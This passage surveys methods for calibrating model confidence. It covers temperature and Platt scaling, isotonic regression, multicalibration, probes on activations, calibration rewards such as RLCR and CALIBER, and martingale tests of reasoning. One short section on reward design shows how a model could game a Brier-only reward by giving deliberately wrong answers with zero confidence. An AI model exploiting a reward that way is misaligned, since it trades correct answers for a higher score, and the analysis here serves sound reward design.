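3. Find the T that gives the lowest average log loss on these cases.
4. Divide the logits by that T on every later case.

Suppose the network gives logits of 4, 2 and 0 on each of 100 held-out cases, and the first answer is right in 67 of them, the second in 24 and the third in 9. The average log loss is 0.98 at temperature T = 1, 0.83 at T = 2 and 0.89 at T = 4, so the best T is close to 2.

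This search is easy because the loss has a single minimum as long as the network gets at least one held-out case wrong, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. At that minimum, the average log loss equals the expected loss if the corrected probabilities were true. In the example, the original probabilities imply an expected loss of 0.44, but the actual loss is 0.98. At T = 2, both are about 0.83.

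A user who sees only a model's probabilities can also apply the method, without the logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same answer as dividing the logits by T. In the example, where T = 2, this means taking square roots.

Temperature scaling fails when the network classifies every held-out case correctly. Lowering the temperature T then always lowers the loss, so fitting T pushes confidence toward 100% on every input. If the held-out set is small, the perfect accuracy may be luck. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at or above 1, so that the correction can only reduce confidence.

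Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017 by testing it against more flexible methods. The table shows the ECE in percent for some of their networks. Isotonic regression, explained below, fits a step function that never decreases, mapping confidence to accuracy. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with its own weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant.

| Network and test | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
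|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 25.5 |
| LeNet, 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 13.2 |
| ResNet, 152 layers, ImageNet | 5.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 | did not converge |
| Averaging network, 20 News articles | 8.0 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Averaging network, Reuters articles | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, did better than matrix scaling, which has 10,100 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With only 5,000 held-out images to fit them on, matrix scaling overfits badly. Guo and colleagues also tried giving each class its own scaling factor, but the fitted factors were nearly identical, so the networks' overconfidence was mostly a matter of the overall scale of the logits. According to Mattei and Loureiro, later studies found that matrix scaling can perform competitively if its parameters are carefully constrained. They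 also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

Log loss can repair a network that was already trained with log loss. The usual explanation is that the network overfitted its training data, as described earlier, and a single parameter fitted on fresh examples can hardly do the same. Mattei and Loureiro caution that theoretical work on simpler models shows a more complicated pattern, in which calibration gets both better and worse as parameters are added.

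### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn–Abers predictors

Many problems have only two outcomes, and a language model's answer is likewise either right or wrong. The confidence is then a single number, and recalibration means finding a curve that turns it into a better one. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two parameters,

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

where z is the score and a and b minimise log loss on the held-out cases. With b = 0 this is temperature scaling, with a equal to 1/T. The extra parameter b can correct a network that leans towards one of the two outcomes.

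Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. Suppose four equally large groups of held-out cases have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and accuracies of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The accuracies of the two middle groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges the groups and assigns both their average accuracy, 0.7. Because the method assumes so little, it can be overconfident at the ends of the scale. If the ten held-out cases with the highest scores were all true, it gives every later case in that range a probability of exactly 1, and any that is false incurs an infinite log loss.

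Venn–Abers predictors reduce this risk by fitting the staircase twice for each new case, once as if its outcome were 0 and once as if it were 1. This gives two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, which a common formula merges into p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). Suppose a new case scores higher than the ten true ones. Adding it as false gives p₀ = 10/11, adding it as true gives p₁ = 1, and the merged probability is 11/12, or about 0.92. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the probability fitted with the actual outcome is calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. The gap between p₀ and p₁ shows how much the result depends on a single case.

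*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared these methods on 21 classifiers, including decision-tree ensembles and several neural networks, using two-outcome problems with tabular data. Venn–Abers predictors lowered log loss by 14.2% on average and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Beta calibration, which fits a three-parameter curve that can bend differently near 0 and near 1, lowered it by 13.7%. Isotonic regression raised log loss slightly but lowered the Brier score by 3.7%. This is consistent with its risk of giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1, because the Brier penalty for a confident mistake is never more than 1, while log loss has no upper limit.

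Recalibration often did harm in Manokhin and Grønhaug's benchmark, even with methods that helped on average. Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8% of runs, so its average gain comes from large improvements to some badly calibrated models. Venn–Abers predictors helped in 63.2% of runs and beta calibration in 67.1%. The strongest classifiers, such as the tree ensemble CatBoost and the pretrained network TabICL, seldom improved. Part of the reason may be that recalibration needs its own labelled cases, which Manokhin and Grønhaug took out of the training data. Venn–Abers predictors more than doubled the processor time per prediction. The benchmark omits temperature scaling and language models, so its rankings don't cover either.

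Stated confidence doesn't come with logits, but one can treat the number as a score and fit any of these curves to it. But a curve gives all cases with the same confidence the same new value. If a model's stated confidence is 95% on every question and half its answers are right, every method will change 95% to 50%. The result is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. In Murphy's terms, a strictly increasing curve improves reliability without changing resolution.

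### Subgroups and distribution shift

A single curve also can't correct errors that cancel out in the average. The model that reported 0.8 on history and chemistry questions was right on 90% of the history and 70% of the chemistry, so it is already calibrated on an even mixture of the two. Any curve has to replace 0.8 with the same number for both subjects, so it can't raise history to 0.9 and lower chemistry to 0.7.

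Multicalibration, a stricter requirement that Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is calibration within every group on a chosen list. The groups may overlap, as with women, patients over 60 and patients from one clinic. The standard procedure looks for a group and a confidence level at which the average outcome differs from the confidence, then shifts the confidence of those cases by the difference. It has to repeat the search because shifting one group may disturb the calibration of another that overlaps with it.

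The procedure must end because each step lowers the average Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't fall below zero. If the predictions for a share s of all cases are off by g on average, shifting them by g lowers the score by s·g². Raising the predictions for the history questions to 0.9 lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, and lowering those for the chemistry questions to 0.7 does the same, so the two shifts together take the score from 0.16 to 0.15. If the procedure ignores gaps below 0.1 and sets smaller than 1% of all cases, each step lowers the score by at least 0.0001, so there can be at most 1,600 steps from a starting score of 0.16.

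Calibrating a model for each group requires a lot of labelled data. With 20 separate groups and 10 levels of confidence, there are 200 averages to estimate, and even with 100 labelled cases for each, the typical error is up to four percentage points. Whoever uses the model must also know which group each case belongs to. For example, a clinic that doesn't record patients' ages can't apply a correction for patients over 60.

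Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out cases and the later ones come from the same distribution. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the school mathematics problems where it reports a confidence of 0.9. A curve fitted to those problems will replace 0.9 with 0.8. If the model is right on only 40% of the university problems where it reports 0.9, the corrected confidence is still 40 points too high, because the curve cannot adjust for the harder problems.

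Some shifts are easier to handle. Multicalibration protects against changes in the mixture of its groups, so a model calibrated separately on history and chemistry questions stays calibrated on a test that is mostly chemistry. A change in how common the outcome is can also be manageable. Suppose a curve is fitted at a hospital where half of the patients tested have a disease, and a doctor then uses the model to screen a population in which one person in 100 has it. If sick people look the same in both places, and healthy people do too, the doctor can use Bayes' rule to correct the model's probabilities, multiplying their odds by 0.01/0.99. A probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, so the correct figure in the screening programme is about 4%. This correction requires a good estimate of how common the disease is, but no new labelled cases.

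### Reading confidence from hidden activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a network's answer is right from the network's activations, the thousands of intermediate values it computes while producing the answer. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The network itself doesn't change. Unlike a recalibration curve, which uses only the stated confidence, a probe can separate answers that have the same stated confidence, so it can improve resolution as well as reliability.

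How well a probe works on new kinds of question is less certain. Damani and colleagues trained a linear probe on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The probe's ECE was 0.10 on new questions from HotpotQA and averaged 0.38 over six other sets. Even on HotpotQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.55, barely better than chance. The model was right 63% of the time, so always reporting 63% would have given a Brier score of 0.233, slightly better than the probe's 0.24.

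In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) obtained mixed results with a slightly larger probe. They trained it on mathematics problems, using the activations of a reasoning model that also had about 7 billion weights. Its ECE was 0.10 on mathematics tests, but 0.18 on programming, 0.26 on science and 0.34 on logic. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model further, rewarding right answers, and fitted a new probe. Its ECE was 0.13 on mathematics, 0.13 on programming, 0.05 on science and 0.15 on logic. The same kind of probe thus transferred well to other subjects only after the model's further training. They don't report AUROC, so some of the low ECEs may reflect confidences that happened to lie near the average accuracy.

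### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training can also aim at calibration directly. For language models, most recent work changes the reward in reinforcement learning. A reward for right answers alone takes no account of the stated confidence, and it pushes models towards overconfidence. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from it. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence that the model states, the reward is

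y − (c − y)²

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average of y is then p, and the expected Brier penalty is (p − c)² + p(1 − p), as in the proof that the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is therefore

p − (p − c)² − p(1 − p)

= p² − (p − c)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is right, so stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward for a given answer. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so better answers still receive a higher expected reward. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, stating those probabilities gives an expected reward of 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

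Without the reward for a right answer, a model could score higher by giving a deliberately wrong one. Under the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reported with 60% confidence, scores −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence scores 0. The wrong answer also scores higher if the reward is kept but log loss replaces the Brier penalty, because the 60% answer then scores 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average.

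The weight λ on the Brier penalty also has a limit. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns p − λp(1 − p) on average, which rises with p over the whole range from 0 to 1 only if λ is at most 1. At λ = 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.12, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). They used it to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer many of them. The model writes a reasoning trace, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. The table compares the RLCR model with the same base model rewarded only for right answers, and with that second model plus a judge, a separate 7-billion-weight model trained to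 predict which answers are right.

| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | AUROC on HotpotQA | ECE on six other sets | AUROC on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same with a judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

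RLCR barely reduced accuracy and improved both ranking and calibration. The trained model's ECE was still 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them summed to about 1 on HotpotQA but often to more than 1 on other datasets.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. Prompting the model trained on right answers alone to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

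According to the derivation, the best possible policy is calibrated with no loss of accuracy, but training only approaches that policy. When Wang and colleagues varied λ in their own experiments with this reward, they found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and no value of λ consistently improved both.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A reasoning model's chance of success changes as it works. Before it starts, this chance is the share of its attempts at the question that would succeed. After it answers, it is the probability that this particular answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state both probabilities.

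Suppose the model answers the same question ten times during training and is right six times. The target for the confidence before reasoning is 0.6 in all ten replies. The target for the confidence after the answer is 1 in the six right replies and 0 in the four wrong ones. Training penalizes the squared difference between each confidence and its target, and also rewards right answers.

The first confidence was hard to train because its training signal is weak. The method learns only from differences in reward between replies to the same question, and the first confidence has the same target in all of those replies. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything at once, the early confidences collapsed to a handful of values, so they trained the first confidence alone for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter model.

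The researchers trained on 30,000 mathematics problems and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods that start from the same model. One of these, "mixed target" in the table, trains a single confidence estimate, given after the answer, on the average of the two targets. A variant of CALIBER swaps the two targets. The table shows results for the smaller model, using the confidence given after the answer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the last two columns show results on sets of factual questions.

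| Training | ECE on mathematics | AUROC on mathematics | ECE on GPQA | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| Mixed target | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.540 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| CALIBER, targets swapped | 0.024 | 0.790 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 |

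Accuracy on mathematics was 78.0% with CALIBER and 78.9% with the reward for right answers. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's training checkpoint using the same 1,000 problems that produced the mathematics results, so those results are somewhat inflated. They did not use the other three sets to choose checkpoints.

With the larger model, CALIBER lost most of its advantage on mathematics. Its ECE was 0.022, compared with 0.029 for RLCR, which ranked the answers slightly better. A method that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, so its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. CALIBER remained clearly better on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.090 for the best alternative.

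Swapping the targets did no harm on mathematics with the smaller model, but it hurt results on unfamiliar questions and with the larger model, probably because of its effect on the confidence reported after the answer. For confidence reported before reasoning, both targets lead to the same best value. If outcomes are 1 in 60% of replies and 0 in the rest, the average squared distance from them is lowest at 0.6, so using single outcomes only adds noise. After the answer, a target of 0.6 for every reply does not train the model to lower its confidence when a particular solution has gone wrong.

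Even with the right targets, reading its own solution changed the model's confidence only a little. On the unfamiliar questions, the smaller model raised its confidence by 5.0 percentage points on average when it was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. The model was still very overconfident on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.296. It answered about 5% of those questions correctly, so always stating 5% confidence would have brought the ECE close to zero.

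The method of Wang and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin (RLCM), trains confidence during the reasoning as well. At chosen points, they cut the trace off, make the model answer several times at once and record the share of right answers. A probe reads the model's activations at each point and learns to predict that share. The model's reward then has two parts, 1 or −1 for a right or wrong final answer and a small bonus for the margin

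average confidence at promising points − average confidence at unpromising points

where a point is promising if at least half of the forced answers are right. Suppose the shares at four points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the probe's confidences are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The margin is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and at the weight of 0.1 that they used, it adds 0.03 to the reward.

The margin rewards reasoning that makes promising points easier for the probe to distinguish from others. It is not a proper score, because it would be largest if the probe output 1 at every promising point and 0 at every other, whatever the true shares. Calibration therefore has to come from the probe's own training, which uses log loss and doesn't alter the model.

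RLCM, applied to a distilled Qwen reasoning model with 7 billion weights, had an average ECE of 0.091 on five mathematics tests, compared with 0.130 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a probe and 0.189 for RLCR. The starting model with a probe had 0.101, so RLCM mainly kept calibration from getting worse while accuracy rose from 54% to 62%. The ranking varied between tests, and on MATH-500, the easiest, RLCR had a lower ECE (0.065) than RLCM (0.133). RLCM's error on that test came entirely from underconfidence.

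The comparison with RLCR changes both the reward and the source of confidence, since RLCR uses stated confidence and RLCM uses a probe. The comparison is also suspect outside mathematics, because RLCR's accuracy on GPQA was 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A fairer test uses the same probe throughout and changes only the reward. The table shows the ECE on OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems, and on two years of AIME, an American school competition.

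| Reward for confidence | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty at the end only | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Brier penalty along the trace | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Margin along the trace (RLCM) | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding confidence along the whole trace, and the margin added less. Each year's AIME set has only 30 problems, so the small difference in the 2024 column means little.

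### What trained confidence tracks

These methods keep much, but not all, of their benefit on new kinds of question, which raises the question of what the models have learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without any reasoning.

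In one study, researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct option on each question, and called this the model's accuracy on that question. They then trained a copy of the model, with a small set of additional weights and a linear probe, to predict this number before answering. The test questions came from topics absent from the training set. Training raised the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73.

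They compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are on one option:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Consistency is closely related to answer agreement, but it is calculated from token probabilities instead of samples. It doesn't depend on which option is correct. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88, while its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

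On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, it correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. Their arithmetic topics resemble one another, and the test problems fall between the training problems in difficulty, while a medical topic such as ophthalmology may have little in common with the rest. When they tested the models trained on arithmetic with science and medical questions, confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across more than 38,000 individual test questions, confidence was closer to consistency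 the further a question was from the training set.

On unfamiliar questions, trained confidence tracks more than consistency. It still correlates strongly with accuracy (0.81), because a competent model is usually right when its probabilities are concentrated on one option. But it fails when the model concentrates them on a wrong answer, since a concentrated distribution doesn't show whether the answer is true. Training on similar questions can teach a model that it does badly on a certain kind of problem. Without similar mistakes in its training, a model that puts most of its probability on Sydney as Australia's capital will tend to report high confidence.

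The probe's position in the network also matters. When Yax and colleagues attached it halfway through the layers instead of at the end, confidence still tracked consistency but lost most of its ability to track accuracy on familiar questions. Consistency was also the first signal to emerge during training. Their models were small and had to recall facts without reasoning, so the results may not carry over to methods such as RLCR and CALIBER, where the model can check a written solution for mistakes before stating its confidence.

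## What extra computation can change about a probability

A fixed model can use more computation on a question by sampling more answers, writing a longer reasoning trace or running a search. A small calibration error doesn't require this extra computation, because a model that reports its overall accuracy as the probability for every answer is already calibrated. The claim that more computation improves calibration can therefore mean either that the calibration error falls, or that it stays the same while resolution rises, so that the probabilities better distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

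Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and reports a confidence of 0.7 every time. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.21. After more computation it gives the same answers, but now reports 0.9 on 50 of them, of which 45 are right, and 0.5 on the other 50, of which 25 are right. The Brier score has fallen to 0.17, but the ECE is still zero, so a study that measured only ECE would find no benefit. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. If still more computation brings the model to 100 right answers, each with a confidence of 0.8, its ECE rises to 0.2 and its Brier score falls to 0.04.

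### Chance, missing information and unfinished reasoning

How much computation can achieve also depends on why the answer is uncertain. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a person who knows a computer's program but not its output. They call her uncertainty empirical if the output depends on a coin toss she didn't see, and logical if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and she hasn't done the calculation. It helps to divide empirical uncertainty further, because she can look up a toss that has already happened but not one still to come.

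| Question | Source of the uncertainty | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the next toss land heads? | Chance in the world | Nothing, before the toss |
| Did the last toss, hidden under a cup, land heads? | Missing information | Looking |
| Is the 87,653rd digit of π even? | Consequences not yet worked out | Calculating |

Thinking alone helps only when the model can work out the answer from what it already knows, as with a digit of π. A model that reasons for an hour about a fair coin flip should still report 0.5, and its expected Brier penalty remains 0.25. A search tool can also supply missing information if somebody has published it.

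Most questions mix these three sources of uncertainty. A model may be unsure who will win next month's election because some relevant events haven't happened, because it hasn't seen some of the polls, and because it hasn't worked out what follows from the polls it has seen. The last two sources are hard to tell apart in a language model. Its weights may hold a fact from the training text that doesn't come up in a short answer, and a longer reasoning trace can recall that fact without any new information from outside the model.

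### Is 8,051 prime?

Arithmetic is a good example because all of the uncertainty is logical. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. Near 8,051 that is about one in nine, so somebody who has done no work on 8,051 should give a probability of 0.11 that it is prime.

She then checks that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. Only ½ × ⅔ × ⅘, or 27%, of all numbers pass this check, and every prime of this size is among them. The share of primes among the numbers that pass is therefore 0.111/0.267, or 0.42. Ruling out 7 as well raises it to 0.49. Finally she finds that 8,051 = 83 × 97, and the probability drops to 0. The table compares the results for 8,051 with the average results if she treats every number of about this size the same way.

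| What she has worked out | Probability that 8,051 is prime | Brier penalty on 8,051 | Average Brier score on all such numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.099 |
| 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.065 |
| 7 doesn't divide it either | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.057 |
| It equals 83 × 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her probabilities are approximately calibrated at every stage. After the first check, for example, she gives 73% of the numbers a probability of 0, and none of those is prime, while about 42% of the rest are prime. The calibration error hardly changes, and all of the improvement in the average score comes from resolution.

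For 8,051 itself, the first two steps made her probability less accurate, and trying the primes in order would have made it much worse. Between 7,500 and 8,500 there are about 109 primes and only three composite numbers without a factor below 83, so after 22 failed divisions she should have been 97% sure that 8,051 was prime. The next division, by 83, would have shown that it is composite. Her reasoning would still be sound, since the great majority of numbers in this range with no factor below 83 are prime.

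The choice of computation matters as well as the amount. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can factor it in one step, because a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b), which here gives 83 × 97.

### Good's argument that free computation cannot hurt

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Suppose a ticket costs 0.30 and pays 1 if a certain number near 8,051 is prime. A bettor who puts the probability at 0.11 should decline, for a gain of zero. If she first tests whether the number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, there is a 27% chance that it is divisible by none of them. The probability that it is prime then rises to 0.42, so she buys the ticket for an expected gain of 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12. Otherwise she declines as before. Testing is therefore worth 0.27 × 0.12, or about 0.03. Its expected value can't be negative,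 because she can always ignore the result. The policy is sound even though she would have the bad luck to lose 0.30 on 8,051, which passes all three tests but isn't prime.

The same reasoning applies to the Brier score. If p is the probability now, p′ the probability after the computation and Y the outcome, then

E[(Y − p)²] − E[(Y − p′)²] = E[(p′ − p)²]

The left side is the expected improvement, which can't be negative because the right side is an average of squares. For the first check on the prime, the expected improvement is 0.267 × 0.306² + 0.733 × 0.111² = 0.034, the fall from 0.099 to 0.065 in the table. The expected improvement is larger when the computation is likely to move the probability further.

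The argument needs several premises:

1. The computation costs nothing.
2. It doesn't change the facts or the available options.
3. The reasoner has coherent probabilities for what she might find, and she knows that she will condition on whatever she does find.
4. The expectation is her own. Somebody who trusts a bad adviser also expects to gain from his advice.

A bounded reasoner, who hasn't worked out all the consequences of what they know, violates the third premise. Under the axioms of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, every true statement of arithmetic follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner is as certain of the 87,653rd digit of π as she is of that sum. She also assigns probability 0 to the false statement "8,051 is prime" before doing any division. Good's theorem therefore doesn't cover the value of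 thinking, because it describes reasoners who have already worked out every consequence of what they know.

The prime-number example avoids this problem by treating 8,051 as a random draw from its neighbours. This works because number theory supplies the frequencies, including how often a number with no small factors is prime. Nobody has such frequencies for the steps of a legal argument or a half-finished proof, so a model reasoning through one has to estimate how much each step should change its confidence, and its estimates can be wrong. The equation holds in actual frequencies only if, among all cases with the same p and p′, a share p′ turn out true. Suppose a model gives its answers 60% confidence and 60% of them are right, and a longer trace raises its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 99%. Its Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.29 despite the higher accuracy.

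### The martingale condition

One symptom of such misjudgement is visible without an answer key. If a reasoner is now at 0.6 but expects to be at 0.8 after an hour's thought, she already has grounds for 0.8 and should move at once. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that may follow it:

E[p′ | p] = p

Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The probability can change a lot, as long as nobody can predict the direction of the change from p. In the prime example, the probability rises from 0.111 to 0.417 for 27% of numbers and falls to 0 for the rest, so the average stays at 0.111.

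Passing the test doesn't show that a model's probabilities are good, because a model that never changes them always passes. Failing it rules out joint calibration, the stricter property from the spam-filter example, which here means calibration among cases that share both the earlier and the later probability. The earlier and later probabilities can still each be calibrated on their own. Suppose half of a set of statements are true. A model first gives each one the correct probability of 0 or 1, then goes wrong in a long trace and ends at 0.5 on all of them. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated, but the model fails the test because the direction of every change is predictable.

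He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the condition to the reasoning traces of language models. They fitted a straight line to the changes:

p′ − p = β₀ + β₁p + error

The score is the slope β₁, which is zero under the martingale condition. If β₁ is 0.1 and β₀ is −0.05, an initial probability of 0.8 rises on average to 0.83, and one of 0.2 falls on average to 0.17. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment.

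They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model worked with no special prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to hold on to its first view. Of the 54 combinations, 51 had a positive score, 48 of them significantly so. Oddly, the three negative scores all came from the prompt to hold on to the first view. The average score was 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on opinions. These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the drift over a whole trace can be larger.

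He and colleagues also had two copies of the same model debate each question. On forecasts, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero, and 12 were slightly negative. But on paper decisions, 11 of the 18 were significantly positive, with values up to 0.25, so debate does not solve the problem in general.

A positive score can come from correcting underconfidence as well as from entrenchment. Suppose a model initially gives 0.6 to statements that are true 80% of the time and 0.4 to statements that are true 20% of the time. If reasoning moves these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 2, a very large violation, but the Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16. Telling this case apart from entrenchment requires knowing the outcomes. On forecasts, the combinations of model and prompt with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. A score near zero went with a Brier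 score slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5, and a score of 0.04 went with one slightly worse. He and colleagues treat the link as causal, but they compared different models and prompts and did not intervene on entrenchment. They also found no such link for paper decisions.

The probabilities may also reflect writing style, because a second model, GPT-4o by default, estimated from the text how strongly each step favoured the statement. Two human raters agreed with it fairly well, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 on about 20 problems each. But many writers open with hedges and close with a verdict, and the second model would rate such a text as increasingly confident even if the first model's answer-token probabilities never changed.

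Other tests on language models examine the effect of new data in the prompt rather than further thought. Two of these tests, both cited by He and colleagues, support different conclusions. Ritwik Gupta and colleagues found in 2025 that models start out biased but update roughly as Bayes' rule requires when shown enough coin flips. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes used the martingale condition in 2024 to reject the hypothesis that models learn from their prompts in a Bayesian way.

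Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues adapted the test to any model that can be updated in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026). They draw imaginary observations from the model's own predictions, update the model on them, and repeat many times. The incoherence ratio is the square of the average shift in the prediction, divided by the variance of the shifts. For example, if a model's prediction is 0.5, and half of the imaginary updates raise it to 0.7 while the rest leave it unchanged, the average shift is 0.1, the variance is 0.01 and the ratio is 1.

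The tests used eight sets of tabular data and no language models. Models that update by exact conditioning had ratios indistinguishable from zero, while the tree ensemble CatBoost had a median of 0.90 on the regression sets. Models that were more coherent over time were not consistently more accurate. TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables, had the lowest log loss on seven of the eight sets in one of its two variants, but on every classification set its ratio was at least ten times that of a nearly coherent method that was generally less accurate.

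Incoherence also affected which observation was chosen next. Several standard formulas for the expected value of a new observation agree when the model is coherent. For the eight approximate models that Reason and colleagues tried on synthetic tasks, two of these formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. Errors in predicting how a model's probabilities will change can therefore lead to a poor choice of observation, as well as a wrong interpretation of the results. The loss from a wrong choice depended mainly on the model's accuracy and was unrelated to the ratio.

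### Logical induction

It is unclear whether any bounded reasoner can meet these standards when the new evidence is only more thought. Philosophers call this the problem of logical non-omniscience, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) offers a partial solution, logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues had worked out in detail in 2016. Instead of requiring that nobody can ever make a Dutch book against the reasoner, they require only that nobody can do so indefinitely with a reasonable amount of computation.

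"Logical Induction" models a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Each day, a slow deductive process outputs more theorems, for example all those with proofs of up to n characters on day n, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders can buy and sell at these prices using any strategy computable in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss stays bounded. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

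Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices. It simulates more and more traders, gives each one a limited budget and combines them into one trader. Each trader's orders must change gradually as prices change, which guarantees that on each day n there are prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The algorithm searches for those prices, so the combined trader never makes more than a dollar in total.

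This criterion has many consequences. If a simple program generates a list of provable statements, the probability assigned to the nth statement on day n approaches 1, even if its proof won't be found until much later. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the probability assigned to "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 0.10. The probabilities also satisfy the martingale condition in the limit, so today's probability approaches the one the reasoner expects to assign after thinking longer.

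The calibration result applies to an efficiently generated list of statements that deduction will eventually prove or disprove. If infinitely many of them receive a probability close to 0.8, the running share of true statements among them either converges to a value close to 0.8 or keeps returning close to 0.8 without converging.

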